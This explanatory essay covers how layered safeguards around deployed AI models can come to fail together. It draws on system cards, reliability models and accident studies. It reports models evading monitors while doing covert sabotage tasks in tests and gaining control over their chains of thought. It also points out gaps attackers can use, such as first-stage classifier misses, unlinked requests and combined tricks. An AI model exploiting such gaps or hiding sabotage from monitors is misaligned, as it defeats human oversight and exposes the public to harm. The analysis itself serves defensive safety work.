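# How layered AI safeguards can become correlated over time

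## Layered AI safeguards and what their independence means

Companies that offer large AI models to the public use several protections against harm. They train the model to decline dangerous requests, screen traffic with other AI systems, monitor accounts and agents over time with software, and have people review some of the cases that the software flags. Each of these protections is a safeguard layer, meant to stop or catch harm that the others miss.

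In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, conceded that none of its mechanisms gives a perfect defence alone, but maintained that together they make the model very difficult to misuse. The second claim holds only to the extent that the layers fail on different requests.

### One request, layer by layer

Suppose a user asks a model to write a working exploit for an unpatched flaw in widely used software. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, both from September 2026, give enough detail to follow the request through a real deployment. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with two sets of safeguards, a strict set for the general public and a looser one for vetted users.

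Refusal training is a safeguard inside the model. The model can see the whole conversation, including anything the user wrote to disguise the purpose, and can decline a request or answer only the safe part. OpenAI trains Astra to withstand jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusal works less well against people who spread harmless-looking steps over several sessions and accounts and combine them afterwards, because no single conversation reveals their purpose. OpenAI includes such users in its threat model.

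The next layer consists of classifiers, which are AI systems, usually smaller than the model they guard, that sort content into allowed and blocked. The simplest arrangement has one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's answer, but the two have begun to merge. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a newer Anthropic design that replaced classifiers that judged an answer in isolation with ones that judge it alongside the preceding conversation.

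Fable 5.1's screening has two stages. A probe, which is a detector that needs little compute, monitors the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while working on a response) across all traffic and passes on whatever looks related to cybersecurity. The probe's output and a separate language model's assessment then determine whether to block the request. On most interfaces, a blocked request goes to an older, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. OpenAI runs fast topical classifiers on every conversation and sends what they flag to a specially trained reasoning model, which blocks high-risk responses. For some higher-risk uses, OpenAI also monitors Astra's activations as it generates a response, and can pause the response while a second check runs.

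A two-stage classifier counts as one layer when it comes to misses, because the second stage receives only what the first stage flags. If the lightweight first stage misses an exploit request, the more compute-intensive second stage never receives it. OpenAI reduces this risk by using more than one kind of topical classifier and escalating when any of them flags a request.

If the answer gets through, slower layers remain. One is the misalignment monitor that OpenAI runs on Astra, mainly to catch an agent acting outside its user's instructions. It reads the conversation, the model's actions and its chain of thought, which is the reasoning the model writes before its answer. The monitor runs while the agent works and can pause or end the session, though OpenAI warns that harm can occur before it intervenes. OpenAI does not apply it to Astra in Chat Completions, one of its programming interfaces.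 In another interface, some requests carry no lasting conversation identifier, so the monitor can raise an alert about them but can't link them together or pause anything.

Account enforcement covers a longer period. Repeated attempts to chain exploits can bring an account to a risk threshold, after which OpenAI may restrict, suspend or ban it. Human review comes last, and only "in certain cases". Reviewers can weigh context that software handles badly, but automated monitors choose the cases they see. Anthropic describes a similar stack around Fable 5, with classifiers, access controls, safety training and offline monitoring.

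The layers already depend on one another. The reviewers depend on the monitors' flags. The probe depends on the activations of the model it guards, and OpenAI has to retrain its activation classifiers for each new model because the patterns differ. Astra also has a stricter refusal boundary that OpenAI switches on for accounts it rates as higher risk, so if it rates a risky account too low, the refusal layer stays at its ordinary setting. A shared dependency is any component, model, dataset, document, setting or team that two or more layers rely on. Some are unavoidable, and many do no harm.

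### Defence in depth

Safety engineers call layered protection defence in depth. It is usually illustrated with the Swiss cheese model, which *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) takes from the accident researcher James Reason. Each protection is a slice of cheese, the holes are the conditions in which it fails, and an accident happens only when the holes in all the slices line up. The paper is about techniques for aligning a model, but its main point, that layers protect less when their failures are correlated, applies directly to filters around a model too. Ten protections that each fail one time in ten would all fail together once in ten billion times if their failures were independent. If they always failed together, they would do so one time in ten, and nine of them would add no protection.

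One drawback of the picture is that the slices look fixed, while in a deployed AI system the holes move whenever somebody retrains a classifier or replaces a monitor.

In nuclear safety, independence is part of the definition of layered defense. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) quotes the US nuclear regulator, which asks for "multiple independent and redundant layers of defense". A redundant layer is a spare, and it is independent if whatever broke the original has not also broken the spare.

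Ee and colleagues describe a near-accident that illustrates the difference. In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs, one of which began its detonation process. That bomb had four safety mechanisms. The fall disengaged one, the break-up of the aircraft made two more useless, and a single low-voltage switch prevented the explosion. Ee and colleagues take this as a warning against relying on one layer or even a handful. It is at least as good a warning against judging protection by the number of layers, because three of the four mechanisms depended on the aircraft staying in one piece, which left the bomb with only one barrier against this accident. Engineers call the loss of several protections from one cause a common-cause failure.

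AI companies tend to ask for less independence between safeguards than the nuclear regulator does. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* refers to "multiple complementary layers of defense", but layers can complement each other without being independent. OpenAI goes further in one passage of the Astra card, where it describes training the model's biology refusals separately from its classifiers and offline measures "to decorrelate our safeguards". This is the right aim, but separately trained layers may still miss the same cases. Only testing them on a shared set of cases can show whether they do.

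### Weaker layers and overlapping misses

A layer's miss rate is the share of harmful cases it fails to stop or flag. A joint miss is a harmful case that every layer under discussion misses. Two layers are independent when knowing that one missed a case does not change the chance that the other missed it. Independence is therefore a property of a set of layers and a population of cases, so no team can find it by inspecting only its own component.

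These terms let us distinguish some changes that people easily confuse. The table uses invented numbers to show how two layers handle 1,000 harmful requests.

| Situation | Refusal training misses | Classifier misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point, with independent misses | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| The classifier gets weaker | 100 | 200 | 20 |
| Both layers get weaker | 200 | 200 | 40 |
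| The layers come to miss the same cases | 100 | 100 | 60 |

When the classifier or both layers get weaker, each affected team can find out from its own tests. In the bottom row, six times as many harmful requests get through both layers as at the start, more than after either of the other changes, yet each team still measures a miss rate of 10%. This increase doesn't trigger an alert because nobody has set a threshold for the last column.

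A layer can change which requests it misses without changing how many it misses. Suppose the refusal team starts training its model on examples that the classifier has labelled. The model now catches some requests that it used to let through, because the classifier recognises them. It also misses some that it used to catch, because the classifier had labelled similar requests as harmless. If the gains and losses balance, the model's overall miss rate stays the same and the team has no reason to look further.

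Safeguard layers at Anthropic have failed together because of a shared dependency. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a flag meant for internal use disabled the company's biological-weapons classifiers on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. The same flag disabled the logging that would have sent the traffic to review. Anthropic later searched the transcripts, and the ones its staff read contained no clearly concerning misuse. The fault was detectable in each layer, because anyone who had counted blocked or logged exchanges on those platforms would have found none. Such counts would not reveal overlapping misses, since every layer goes on blocking and logging at its usual rate.

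Ordinary safeguard work produces figures for one layer at a time. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes rewriting the rules behind the company's biology classifier and retraining it, which cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use content. That is an appropriate check for the classifier's owners, but it measures only the classifier. To learn whether the model would also fail to refuse the requests the classifier still misses, somebody has to run both layers on the same requests and compare the results case by case. OpenAI's jailbreak tests of Astra have the same limit, because the company ran them on the model without its production safeguards. OpenAI noted that the tests measure only one layer.

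The laboratories also attack the whole stack at once. OpenAI ran automated searches for jailbreaks against Astra together with its safeguards, and outside testers could see which stage had blocked an attempt. SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group, found that the safeguarded Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Such a test can detect a rise in joint misses if it includes the affected requests and is run after the change. Both conditions are hard to meet. One measured part of OpenAI's automated red-teaming took an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, which is hard to repeat every time a team adjusts a classifier. A single end-to-end score also combines the strength of the layers with the overlap in what they miss, so an improvement in one can hide a decline in the other.

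### Separate teams and separate failures

A company might say its layers are independent because different teams build them or because it buys one from an outside vendor. This organisational independence protects against some problems, such as one manager's bad decision or one engineer's mistaken assumption. Independence of failure depends on which harmful cases get past each layer, and layers built by entirely separate teams can still miss the same ones.

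Anthropic has described its detection classifiers as Claude models with special prompts or fine-tuning. Its main offline monitor, which looks for misbehaviour by its models, is also a Claude model. If all Claude models share a blind spot, assigning the layers to different teams will not remove it. The fact that the layers use related models does not prove that shared blind spots are serious, and their size has to be measured.

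OpenAI's misalignment monitor relies partly on a chain of thought written by the model it monitors, no matter who maintains the monitor. OpenAI reports that Astra has more control over its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol had, and that Astra can sometimes evade internal monitors when testers instruct it to sabotage a task. A monitor can become less effective in this way even if its own code doesn't change.

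Conversely, one team can build two layers from different data and signals, and their misses may hardly overlap. Dividing the layers between teams can even create a problem, because when each team owns one layer and reports only that layer's miss rate, it is easy for no one to be responsible for checking how much the misses overlap.

The layers also change over time. Between the risk assessment for an earlier model, Mythos Preview, and the release of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic moved its offline monitor from Claude Opus 4.6 to the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. It then found that Mythos 5.1 could complete a covert side task without detection 22% of the time with extended thinking off and 13.9% with it on. Against the older monitor, Mythos Preview had managed 15% in both settings. These figures are useful, but they don't show whether another layer would catch the cases the monitor misses. An upgrade that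 a team tests only in this way is a local change, meaning one that a team makes and tests for its own component without examining its effect on the set of layers. Running systems also depart from their recorded settings without anyone deciding to change them, which engineers call configuration drift.

Can a series of local changes, each sensible and each passing its test, remove the independence that a set of safeguards had at launch? If so, which records or measurements would show that this had happened?

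## How correlated misses change the protection that layers give

The joint miss rate of independent layers is the product of their individual miss rates. If two layers each miss 10% of harmful requests, 1% get past both, as in the earlier table, and a third layer of the same quality lowers that to 0.1%. This is why a company can hope to get strong protection from several mediocre layers.

Without independence, the rule needs a correction. For two layers, A and B:

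joint miss rate = (A's miss rate × B's miss rate) + covariance

The covariance measures how much more often the two layers miss the same case than they would by chance. It is zero if the layers are independent, positive if their misses tend to coincide, and negative if each layer tends to catch what the other misses. In the last row of the earlier table, both layers miss 6% of cases, with one percentage point coming from the product rule and five from the covariance. The joint miss rate for these two layers could be anywhere from 0% to 10%, depending on their design, compared with 1% if they were independent.

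*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies this correction to AI models that write software and AI models that check it, and the same algebra works for safeguards. Layers A and B each have some probability of missing a given harmful case, and the average of that probability over all cases is the layer's miss rate. If the two probabilities tend to be high for the same cases, their covariance is positive. Ghanem points out that the same checker can therefore be independent of one partner and correlated with another. A change in the mix of cases can also alter the covariance, even if neither component changes.

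This calculation assumes that the layers fail independently on any given case. A switch that turns both off breaks that assumption, because both then miss even the easiest requests. Correlated misses can therefore arise either because some cases are hard for both layers or because one cause disables both, and each of these has its own mathematical model.

### Cases that are hard for everyone

The theory of hard cases comes from software engineering. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. The method's supporters hoped that versions written separately would fail independently.

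Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this hope was probably mistaken. They imagined all the programmers who might have been given the job and considered, for each possible input, the share whose program would get it wrong. This share, which they called the intensity and later writers call the difficulty, varies from input to input.

Now pick two programmers at random and keep them from ever meeting. If 30% of the population fails on some input, the chance that both programs fail on it is 30% of 30%. To get the overall rate of joint failure, square the difficulty of each input and average the results. The average of a set of squares equals the square of the average plus the variance, so:

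joint failure rate = (average failure rate)² + variance of the difficulty

The variance in difficulty is positive whenever some inputs are harder than others, so even two teams with no contact will, on average, fail together more often than the product rule predicts. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with a pair of coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails 40% of the time, and under another 60%. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails in 26% of tosses instead of 25%.

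Correlated misses can greatly weaken the protection that layered safeguards give. Suppose 90% of harmful requests are plainly worded and each layer misses 1% of them, while the other 10% are disguised and each layer misses 41% of those. Each layer then misses 5% of requests overall. If the layers' misses are independent within each group, two layers jointly miss 1.69% of requests, nearly seven times the 0.25% they would miss if their misses were independent overall. Three such layers miss 0.69%, compared with 0.0125% under overall independence. The layers share no component, so moving their teams to separate companies wouldn't lower these rates. Lowering them requires making disguised requests easier to catch or adding a layer that catches them reliably.

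A low miss rate does not guarantee independence. Eckhardt and Lee considered hypothetical programs that fail on average twice in 10,000 inputs. If the programs failed independently, a majority vote would need five of them to get its failure rate below one in a billion. It would need seventeen if difficulty varied across inputs in the way Eckhardt and Lee thought plausible. They had no data on real difficulty, so seventeen is an illustration. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify the assumption of independence when the required failure rates are extremely low.

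### Layers that find different cases hard

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, the programmers all come from one population, so they all find the same inputs hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the versions come from different development methods, each with its own pattern of difficulty. The covariance between two patterns then replaces the variance in the formula. Because this covariance can be negative, two versions can, in theory, fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

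In the example, the joint miss rate falls if the two layers are weak against different kinds of requests. Suppose layer A misses 41% of disguised requests, which make up a tenth of the total, and 1% of everything else. Layer B misses 41% of a different tenth, the requests that spread a harmful task over several sessions, and 1% of everything else. Each layer still misses 5% of requests overall, but their joint miss rate is now 0.09%. That is about a third of the rate if their misses were independent, and a nineteenth of the rate when both layers are weak against disguised requests.

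Littlewood and Strigini (2004) argue in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* that keeping teams, power supplies and equipment separate can at best make failures independent, and in practice will probably fall short of that. Forcing the teams to use different methods may do better, though there is no clear guide to how much. Designers who know each component's weaknesses can be more precise, and Littlewood and Strigini want each layer to be especially strong against the threats most likely to get through the others. They also report experiments in which different methods of finding software faults did better together than they would have if their misses were independent.

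Aircraft designers use the same idea when they install instruments that estimate speed or altitude from different physical principles, an example from *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001). Some AI safeguards also differ in this way. Account enforcement tracks behaviour over many sessions, where refusal training is weakest. Two classifiers that read the same text and look for the same signs of harm are more like Eckhardt and Lee's programmers.

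These models describe a system at one moment. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* extends them to versions that change during debugging, and examines how testing makes each version more reliable but may also make the versions less diverse. Suppose both layers in the last example receive extra training on the same collection of hard requests. Each will probably improve, but the remaining misses of both layers will increasingly be on the kinds of requests that the collection left out. The joint miss rate may still fall, but by less than each team would expect from its own layer's improvement.

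### A single cause that disables every layer

For failures with a common cause, engineers who assess nuclear plants and other safety systems often use the beta-factor model. It divides each layer's misses into two parts. A fraction, the beta factor, comes from causes that disable all the layers at once. The rest happen independently. If each of *n* layers has miss rate *p* and the beta factor is β, then approximately:

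joint miss rate = βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

The first term is the share of cases missed because of the common cause. The second applies the product rule to the remaining misses.

Three layers that each miss 5% of harmful requests would jointly miss 0.05³, or 0.0125%, if their misses were independent. With a beta factor of 2%, a common cause accounts for 2% of each layer's misses, so 0.1% of harmful requests get past all three layers for that reason. Independent misses add 0.049³, or about 0.012%, for a total of about 0.11%. With a beta factor of 10%, the common cause contributes 0.5% and independent misses about 0.009%, for a total of about 0.51%. The table shows the results per million harmful requests and the effect of adding a fourth layer of the same quality.

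| Beta factor | Each layer misses | Three layers all miss | Compared with independence | Four layers all miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 50,000 | 125 | 1 × | 6 |
| 2% | 50,000 | 1,118 | 9 × | 1,006 |
| 10% | 50,000 | 5,091 | 41 × | 5,004 |

If a series of local changes moved this system from the top row to the bottom row, 41 times as many harmful requests would get through, and no team would see the change in its own miss rate.

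If the layers are independent, adding a fourth cuts joint misses from 125 to 6 per million. With a beta factor of 10%, it removes fewer than 2% of them, because the common cause disables the new layer too. Halving the beta factor to 5% would cut the three layers' joint misses to about 2,600 per million. To do as well by improving the layers, every team would have to halve its miss rate. Which option is cheaper depends on the system, but it is worth comparing them before commissioning another classifier.

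The model is crude because it allows for causes that disable every layer and causes that disable one, but not for a cause that disables two of the three. It also can't represent layers that together miss fewer requests than independent layers would, and it works poorly for hard cases. In the earlier example of disguised requests, matching the joint miss rate of two layers requires a beta factor of about 31%, while matching that of three layers requires about 14%, although the layers and the requests are the same. Eckhardt and Lee doubted that any single correlation coefficient could capture how joint failures vary from input to input, and this example supports their doubt. The beta factor is better suited to faults such as the internal flag at Anthropic that disabled both the biological-weapons classifiers and the logging on some of its platforms.

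The values of 2% and 10% are also assumptions. Nobody has published a beta factor for the safeguards around a deployed AI model. The example shows that even a small beta factor matters. Good layers that fail independently rarely miss together, so even a rare common cause soon produces most of the joint misses.

### Experiments with separately written programs

The best evidence on whether separately built components fail independently comes from software. Knight and Leveson reported the classic test in their 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, for a simplified missile-defence system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random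 tests before it entered the experiment. Each got a different set, so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their answers with those of a heavily tested reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, compared with about 127 times expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent. On each of two inputs, eight programs failed. Programs from different universities also failed on the same inputs, so a shared classroom doesn't explain the joint failures.

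Some of the programmers made the same mistake of considering only one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. This fault caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed whenever the second did. Knight and Leveson had tested one small application, and they concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the independence assumption predicts.

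Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They gave the original specification to 69 combinations of agent software, language model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests, and the researchers ran these on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115.36 expected if failures were independent. Many of the failures occurred because programs drew a circle through three points where the specification required the smallest circle containing them. Programs by different agents and in different languages made this mistake.

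Redundancy still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and had each group vote. The average number of failures fell from 387.44 for a single program to 130.99 for a group, and 11,844 groups never failed. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while the worst group failed 419 times. Dividing the total failures among only the groups that failed gives an average of about 416 each, so nearly all of them were failing on the same block of inputs. Voting removed the mistakes that only one program made, but almost none of the mistakes that programs shared.

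A single specification might be unusual, but *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covers 224 programming-contest problems, twelve language models, five programming languages and three styles of prompt. For each pair of programs, it compares the number of tests that both fail with the number expected if each program's failures were spread randomly across the tests. On ordinary inputs, about 66% of pairs failed together significantly more often than expected. On edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size, about 72% did.

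Nogueira and colleagues also calculated that voting among three programs achieved 0.43 of the improvement in reliability that independent failures would have allowed, and voting among five achieved 0.44. When all the programs came from the same model, the figures dropped to 0.27 and 0.24. Changing the prompt made little difference. In a manual inspection of about 650 faulty programs, failures that looked different often had the same cause. For one problem, 34 faulty programs showed 16 distinct patterns of failure, most of which came from the same flawed approach.

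One weakness of this study is that its baseline treats all tests within a category as equally hard, so some of the measured correlation must come from hard tests rather than from habits the models share. The source of the correlation hardly matters to someone who relies on the vote, because the programs fail together either way, but it does matter for choosing a remedy. The comparison between one model and several is more informative for that choice, because mixing models recovered some of the lost benefit.

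All three experiments studied programs rather than AI safeguards, so it would be a mistake to apply their numbers to safeguards. The programs all attempt the same task, whereas the layers around an AI model often do different jobs, which may make their misses overlap less. The programs' outputs are also combined by vote, while any one layer can stop a harmful request. The inputs came from test generators, and nobody was trying to get past the programs. The experiments do establish that separate authorship is weak evidence that components fail independently, and that redundant components can be worth having even when their failures are correlated.

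### Attackers who look for the overlap

The magazine Foom reported on Dung and Mai's argument that common alignment techniques can fail together. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that it doesn't matter whether failures are normally correlated, because an intelligent adversary can make them happen at the same time. The commenter allowed that such an analysis might help with current systems, but was more worried about powerful future ones. The article's author accepted the criticism as valid.

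The objection has a lot of merit. Suppose one trick gets a request past refusal training and an unrelated trick gets it past the classifier. In ordinary traffic, hardly anybody uses both, so the layers seem independent. An attacker who knows both tricks can put them in the same prompt. If the tricks don't interfere with each other, the product of the two ordinary miss rates can't be used to estimate this attacker's chance of success.

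But this objection is to measuring the rates on the wrong cases. Every miss rate and every covariance is an average over some distribution of cases. Littlewood and colleagues make the same point about ordinary software, whose reliability is always specific to a particular environment. A figure measured on last month's traffic describes last month's users, most of whom were probably not trying very hard to get past the safeguards.

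In the example of disguised requests, three layers each miss 1% of plain requests and 41% of disguised ones, and a tenth of harmful requests are disguised. Overall, 0.69% of harmful requests get past all three layers, so someone who drew requests at random from this mixture would need about 145 attempts, on average, to get one through. If the layers' misses were independent over the mixture, the average would be 8,000. An attacker who has learned to disguise every request gets 6.9% of them through and needs about 15 attempts.

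The layers are independent among this attacker's requests because all the requests are equally hard. The covariance is zero, and 41% × 41% × 41% gives the exact joint miss rate. A company that tested its safeguards only on disguised requests would find no correlation, even though the system lets through one attack in fifteen. This is a good reason to report the joint miss rate alongside any measure of correlation, and to state which cases both were measured on.

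In the extreme case, the attacker finds a single request that every layer reliably misses and keeps repeating it. The joint miss rate over those requests is then 100%, and correlation can't raise it further. Littlewood and Strigini recognise that once intruders discover a hole, they may exploit it intensively until somebody fixes it, so attacks after the discovery follow a different pattern from those before. They still defend using probability to describe deliberate attacks, because the attacker doesn't know everything about the system, and the system's owner doesn't know what the attacker will try or when an attack will succeed.

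Until an attacker finds a request that every layer misses, protection depends on how many such requests exist and how hard they are to find. Overlap between the layers' misses affects both. If no request gets past every layer, even a very capable attacker can't find one. If a few do, the attacker has to search for them, and the search takes longer when the changes that get a request past one layer make it easier for another to catch. For example, a heavily coded request might get past a classifier, but the coding could cause an account monitor to flag it. Layers that share a weakness don't add this difficulty, because the same trick gets a request past all of them.

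Ordinary traffic can't show whether real attacks combine easily or interfere with each other. That requires evidence from people or programs that attack the whole stack and adapt to its responses, as OpenAI's automated searches against Astra did. The results apply only to attackers of similar skill and persistence, and they become less reliable as attackers learn and the layers change.

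## How separate teams' changes create shared dependencies

A company's safeguards can lose their independence without anyone intending it. Suppose one team runs a prompt classifier that must handle forty languages. The classifier has to be large, which makes it slow, and the team spends much of its time collecting training examples in languages none of its members read. The team that monitors accounts already runs a fast translation service. If the classifier team sends its prompts through that service first, it can switch to a small classifier that handles only English.

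The team makes the switch and tests the new classifier on its own collection of prompts. The classifier responds faster, blocks fewer harmless requests and still misses 10% of the harmful ones. A reviewer checks the code, the test results and the extra load on the translation service, and approves the change. The review contains no mistakes, but the classifier and the account monitor now read the same translations, so a request that loses its harmful meaning in translation can get past both. The old classifier also had weaknesses in those languages, but the account monitor didn't share them.

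The change doesn't show up in either team's figures. The monitoring team hasn't changed anything, so it has no reason to run a test, and nobody at this company is responsible for the joint miss rate.

A team can do similar damage by relaxing a setting, with no new component involved. Take the two layers from the earlier table, refusal training and a classifier, which each miss 100 of 1,000 harmful requests and jointly miss 10. Suppose that 100 of the requests pose as coursework. Students complain that the model refuses their homework, so the refusal team makes it more lenient about coursework and stricter about everything else. The model now misses 50 of the coursework requests and 50 of the other 900. A few months later the classifier team, which gets the same complaints, makes the same trade. If the layers' misses are independent within each group of requests, the totals are:

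| Stage | Refusal training misses | Classifier misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before either change | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| After the refusal team's change | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| After the classifier team's change | 100 | 100 | 28 |

The first change was harmless, and even testing both layers together would have found nothing wrong. The second change was identical, but it nearly tripled the number of requests that get through. If the teams had acted in the opposite order, the classifier's change would have been the harmless one. The teams shared no components, but they did share a source of complaints. Reviewers who each looked at only one layer would have approved both changes, however careful they were.

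### Explanations from accident research

Safety researchers have described versions of this process in ferries, chemical plants, air forces and nuclear sites. Jens Rasmussen gave the most general account in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997). He pictured work as movement inside three boundaries, beyond which the business fails, the workload becomes unacceptable, or the work becomes unsafe. People keep trying small variations in how they do the job. Management pushes them away from business failure by asking for efficiency, and their own wish to save effort pushes them away from an unacceptable workload, so over time they tend to drift towards unsafe work.

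Layered protection makes this drift harder to notice because, as Rasmussen argued, breaching one defence has no immediate visible effect while others are in place. How far one person can safely go also depends on which defences other people have already breached. He concluded that defences in depth are likely to degenerate wherever pressure for cost-effectiveness dominates. In the coursework example, the refusal team's change used up safety margin that the classifier team would later need, and no measurement available to the classifier team showed this. Rasmussen also expected the decision-makers in one system to face the same kind of competitive stress, which would explain why separate teams so often make concessions in the same place.

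Rasmussen drew on court reports about the disasters at Flixborough, Bhopal, Chernobyl and Zeebrugge. He traced the decisions behind the last of these, the capsizing of a ferry in 1987. A shipyard added equipment that made the ship heavier, truck companies routinely loaded too much, and the ferry company carried too many passengers, all of which made the ship less stable. Managers elsewhere in the company transferred the ship to a port with a different berth and put its crews under time pressure, which changed the docking procedure. Each department was trying to run its own part economically, and none could see the state of all the defences.

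Court reports are a biased sample, because courts don't investigate companies that took the same shortcuts for years and never had an accident. Rasmussen's cases make the drift believable, but they don't show how often it ends in disaster or how often somebody stops it. A later simulation, *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem*, reproduced the behaviour he described. This is evidence that his account is internally consistent, though the simulation started from his assumptions.

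Rasmussen's drift depends on pressure from cost or effort. In *Friendly Fire*, Scott Snook, a US Army officer, described a subtler process he called practical drift, in which what people do slowly diverges from the written procedure. Someone departs from a rule because the work goes better that way, nothing bad happens, and the departure becomes normal. Having several layers of protection adds a further danger, because each group may depart from the rules while assuming that the other groups still follow them.

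Snook's book rests on one accident. On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq and killed all 26 people aboard. The military had many protections against exactly this, and Leveson, Allen and Storey, in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, give an account of how several of them came apart:

- Written orders required fighters to sweep the no-fly zone before any other allied aircraft entered. The helicopters made frequent trips to a town just inside it, so they had an official exception. Nobody had told the fighter pilots.
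- The helicopters stayed on the radio frequency for the flight to the zone instead of switching to the one used inside it. The operation's commander had heard this described as a safety measure, because the Army's radios lacked the Air Force's new anti-jamming technology.
- Orders told the fighter pilots to turn off the anti-jamming mode when they spoke to several types of aircraft with older radios. The list left out Black Hawks.
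- The helicopters were transmitting the identification code for Turkey, not the one for the zone.
- The rules of engagement were deliberately cautious, but briefings had reduced them to a simplified form.

The last check was the fighter pilots' eyesight. Their training photographs showed Black Hawks from the ground and without the extra fuel tanks that these ones carried, and the lead pilot mistook them for a Russian-made type that Iraq flew. Almost everyone involved had told the pilots that there were no friendly helicopters in the zone, which probably made a doubtful identification easier to accept. Helicopter pilots had complained six months earlier that fighters were locking radar onto them too often, but the Army did not change its radios until after the accident.

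Leveson and colleagues trace the radio problem to what they call asynchronous evolution, in which one part of a system changes but the parts that must work with it do not. Their explanation covers a case that Rasmussen and Snook leave out, where an improvement, such as a radio that is harder to jam, can cause damage without anyone taking shortcuts or bending rules. AI safeguards face the same risk whenever a company replaces a model but keeps the monitor that reads its chain of thought.

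Snook and Leveson's group both studied the same accident, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had studied different accidents. An official familiar with the investigations said they had found more than 130 mistakes. An accident with that many mistakes can provide examples for many theories, and Leveson and colleagues acknowledge that the published accounts differ, in some respects significantly.

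After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the United States to post more guards at its nuclear facilities. In his 2004 article *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that this extra layer of protection could make the facilities less secure for three reasons. An added guard may introduce a failure that defeats the other guards too, for instance by secretly working for the attackers. Guards may slacken because they believe that others are keeping watch, which Sagan called social shirking. Managers who feel better protected may take greater risks.

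Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system as it gained guards, and the results supported two of these three hypotheses. Like the simulation of Rasmussen's model, this one shows what follows if people behave as the theory expects, rather than how guards have been observed to behave.

An understaffed safeguard team may sensibly skip a class of attacks that another layer handles well, so shirking need not come from laziness. This becomes a problem if the other layer has changed since anyone last checked, or if its team has skipped the same class for the same reason. It is less clear whether people also make less effort when the other layer is a machine. *Lean back or lean in?*, a study of human-robot teams, found that researchers had paid this question little attention. It predicts that people will hold back effort when nobody can trace the shared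 outcome to one team member. A joint miss is hard to trace in this way because every layer had the same chance to stop the attack.

### What studies of configuration drift measure

These theories explain accidents after the event. Research on configuration drift looks at systems that are still running, and some of it has numbers.

Cloud engineers often record the intended settings of their servers and networks in files, and a tool such as Terraform makes the real system match. This practice is called infrastructure as code. Drift begins when somebody changes the real system by another route and doesn't update the files. *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (Yang, Guan and colleagues, 2025) uses interviews at a major cloud provider to explain why engineers do this. During an incident, they need a fix at once. When they tune performance, they try many values,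 and using a dashboard is quicker than changing code for each trial. When they debug a live system, they turn on extra logging that the files have no convenient way to describe. These changes are all valid, but Terraform can undo them if they aren't recorded, because it treats the files as correct and overwrites whatever disagrees with them.

Drift can also occur without anyone deciding to change anything. *RIVA* (2026) mentions automated scaling and bugs that create a resource with missing or wrong attributes and report no error. Copied defaults and temporary exceptions that outlive their purpose are two more plausible sources, but neither *RIVA* nor the paper by Yang and colleagues measures how much drift they cause. Yang and colleagues tested their repair tool on 372 cases of drift they had injected themselves, so their results don't show how common drift is.

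In *Omnipresent availability risks in cloud software*, the engineer Lorin Hochstein (2026) names manual fixes for minor incidents as a common contributor to major ones. This is his impression from reading write-ups of major cloud incidents, and he has called it a conjecture. He argues that people have less tooling and less practice for changes they rarely make. His argument suggests that a company should be wary of safeguard settings that someone changed in a hurry during an emergency.

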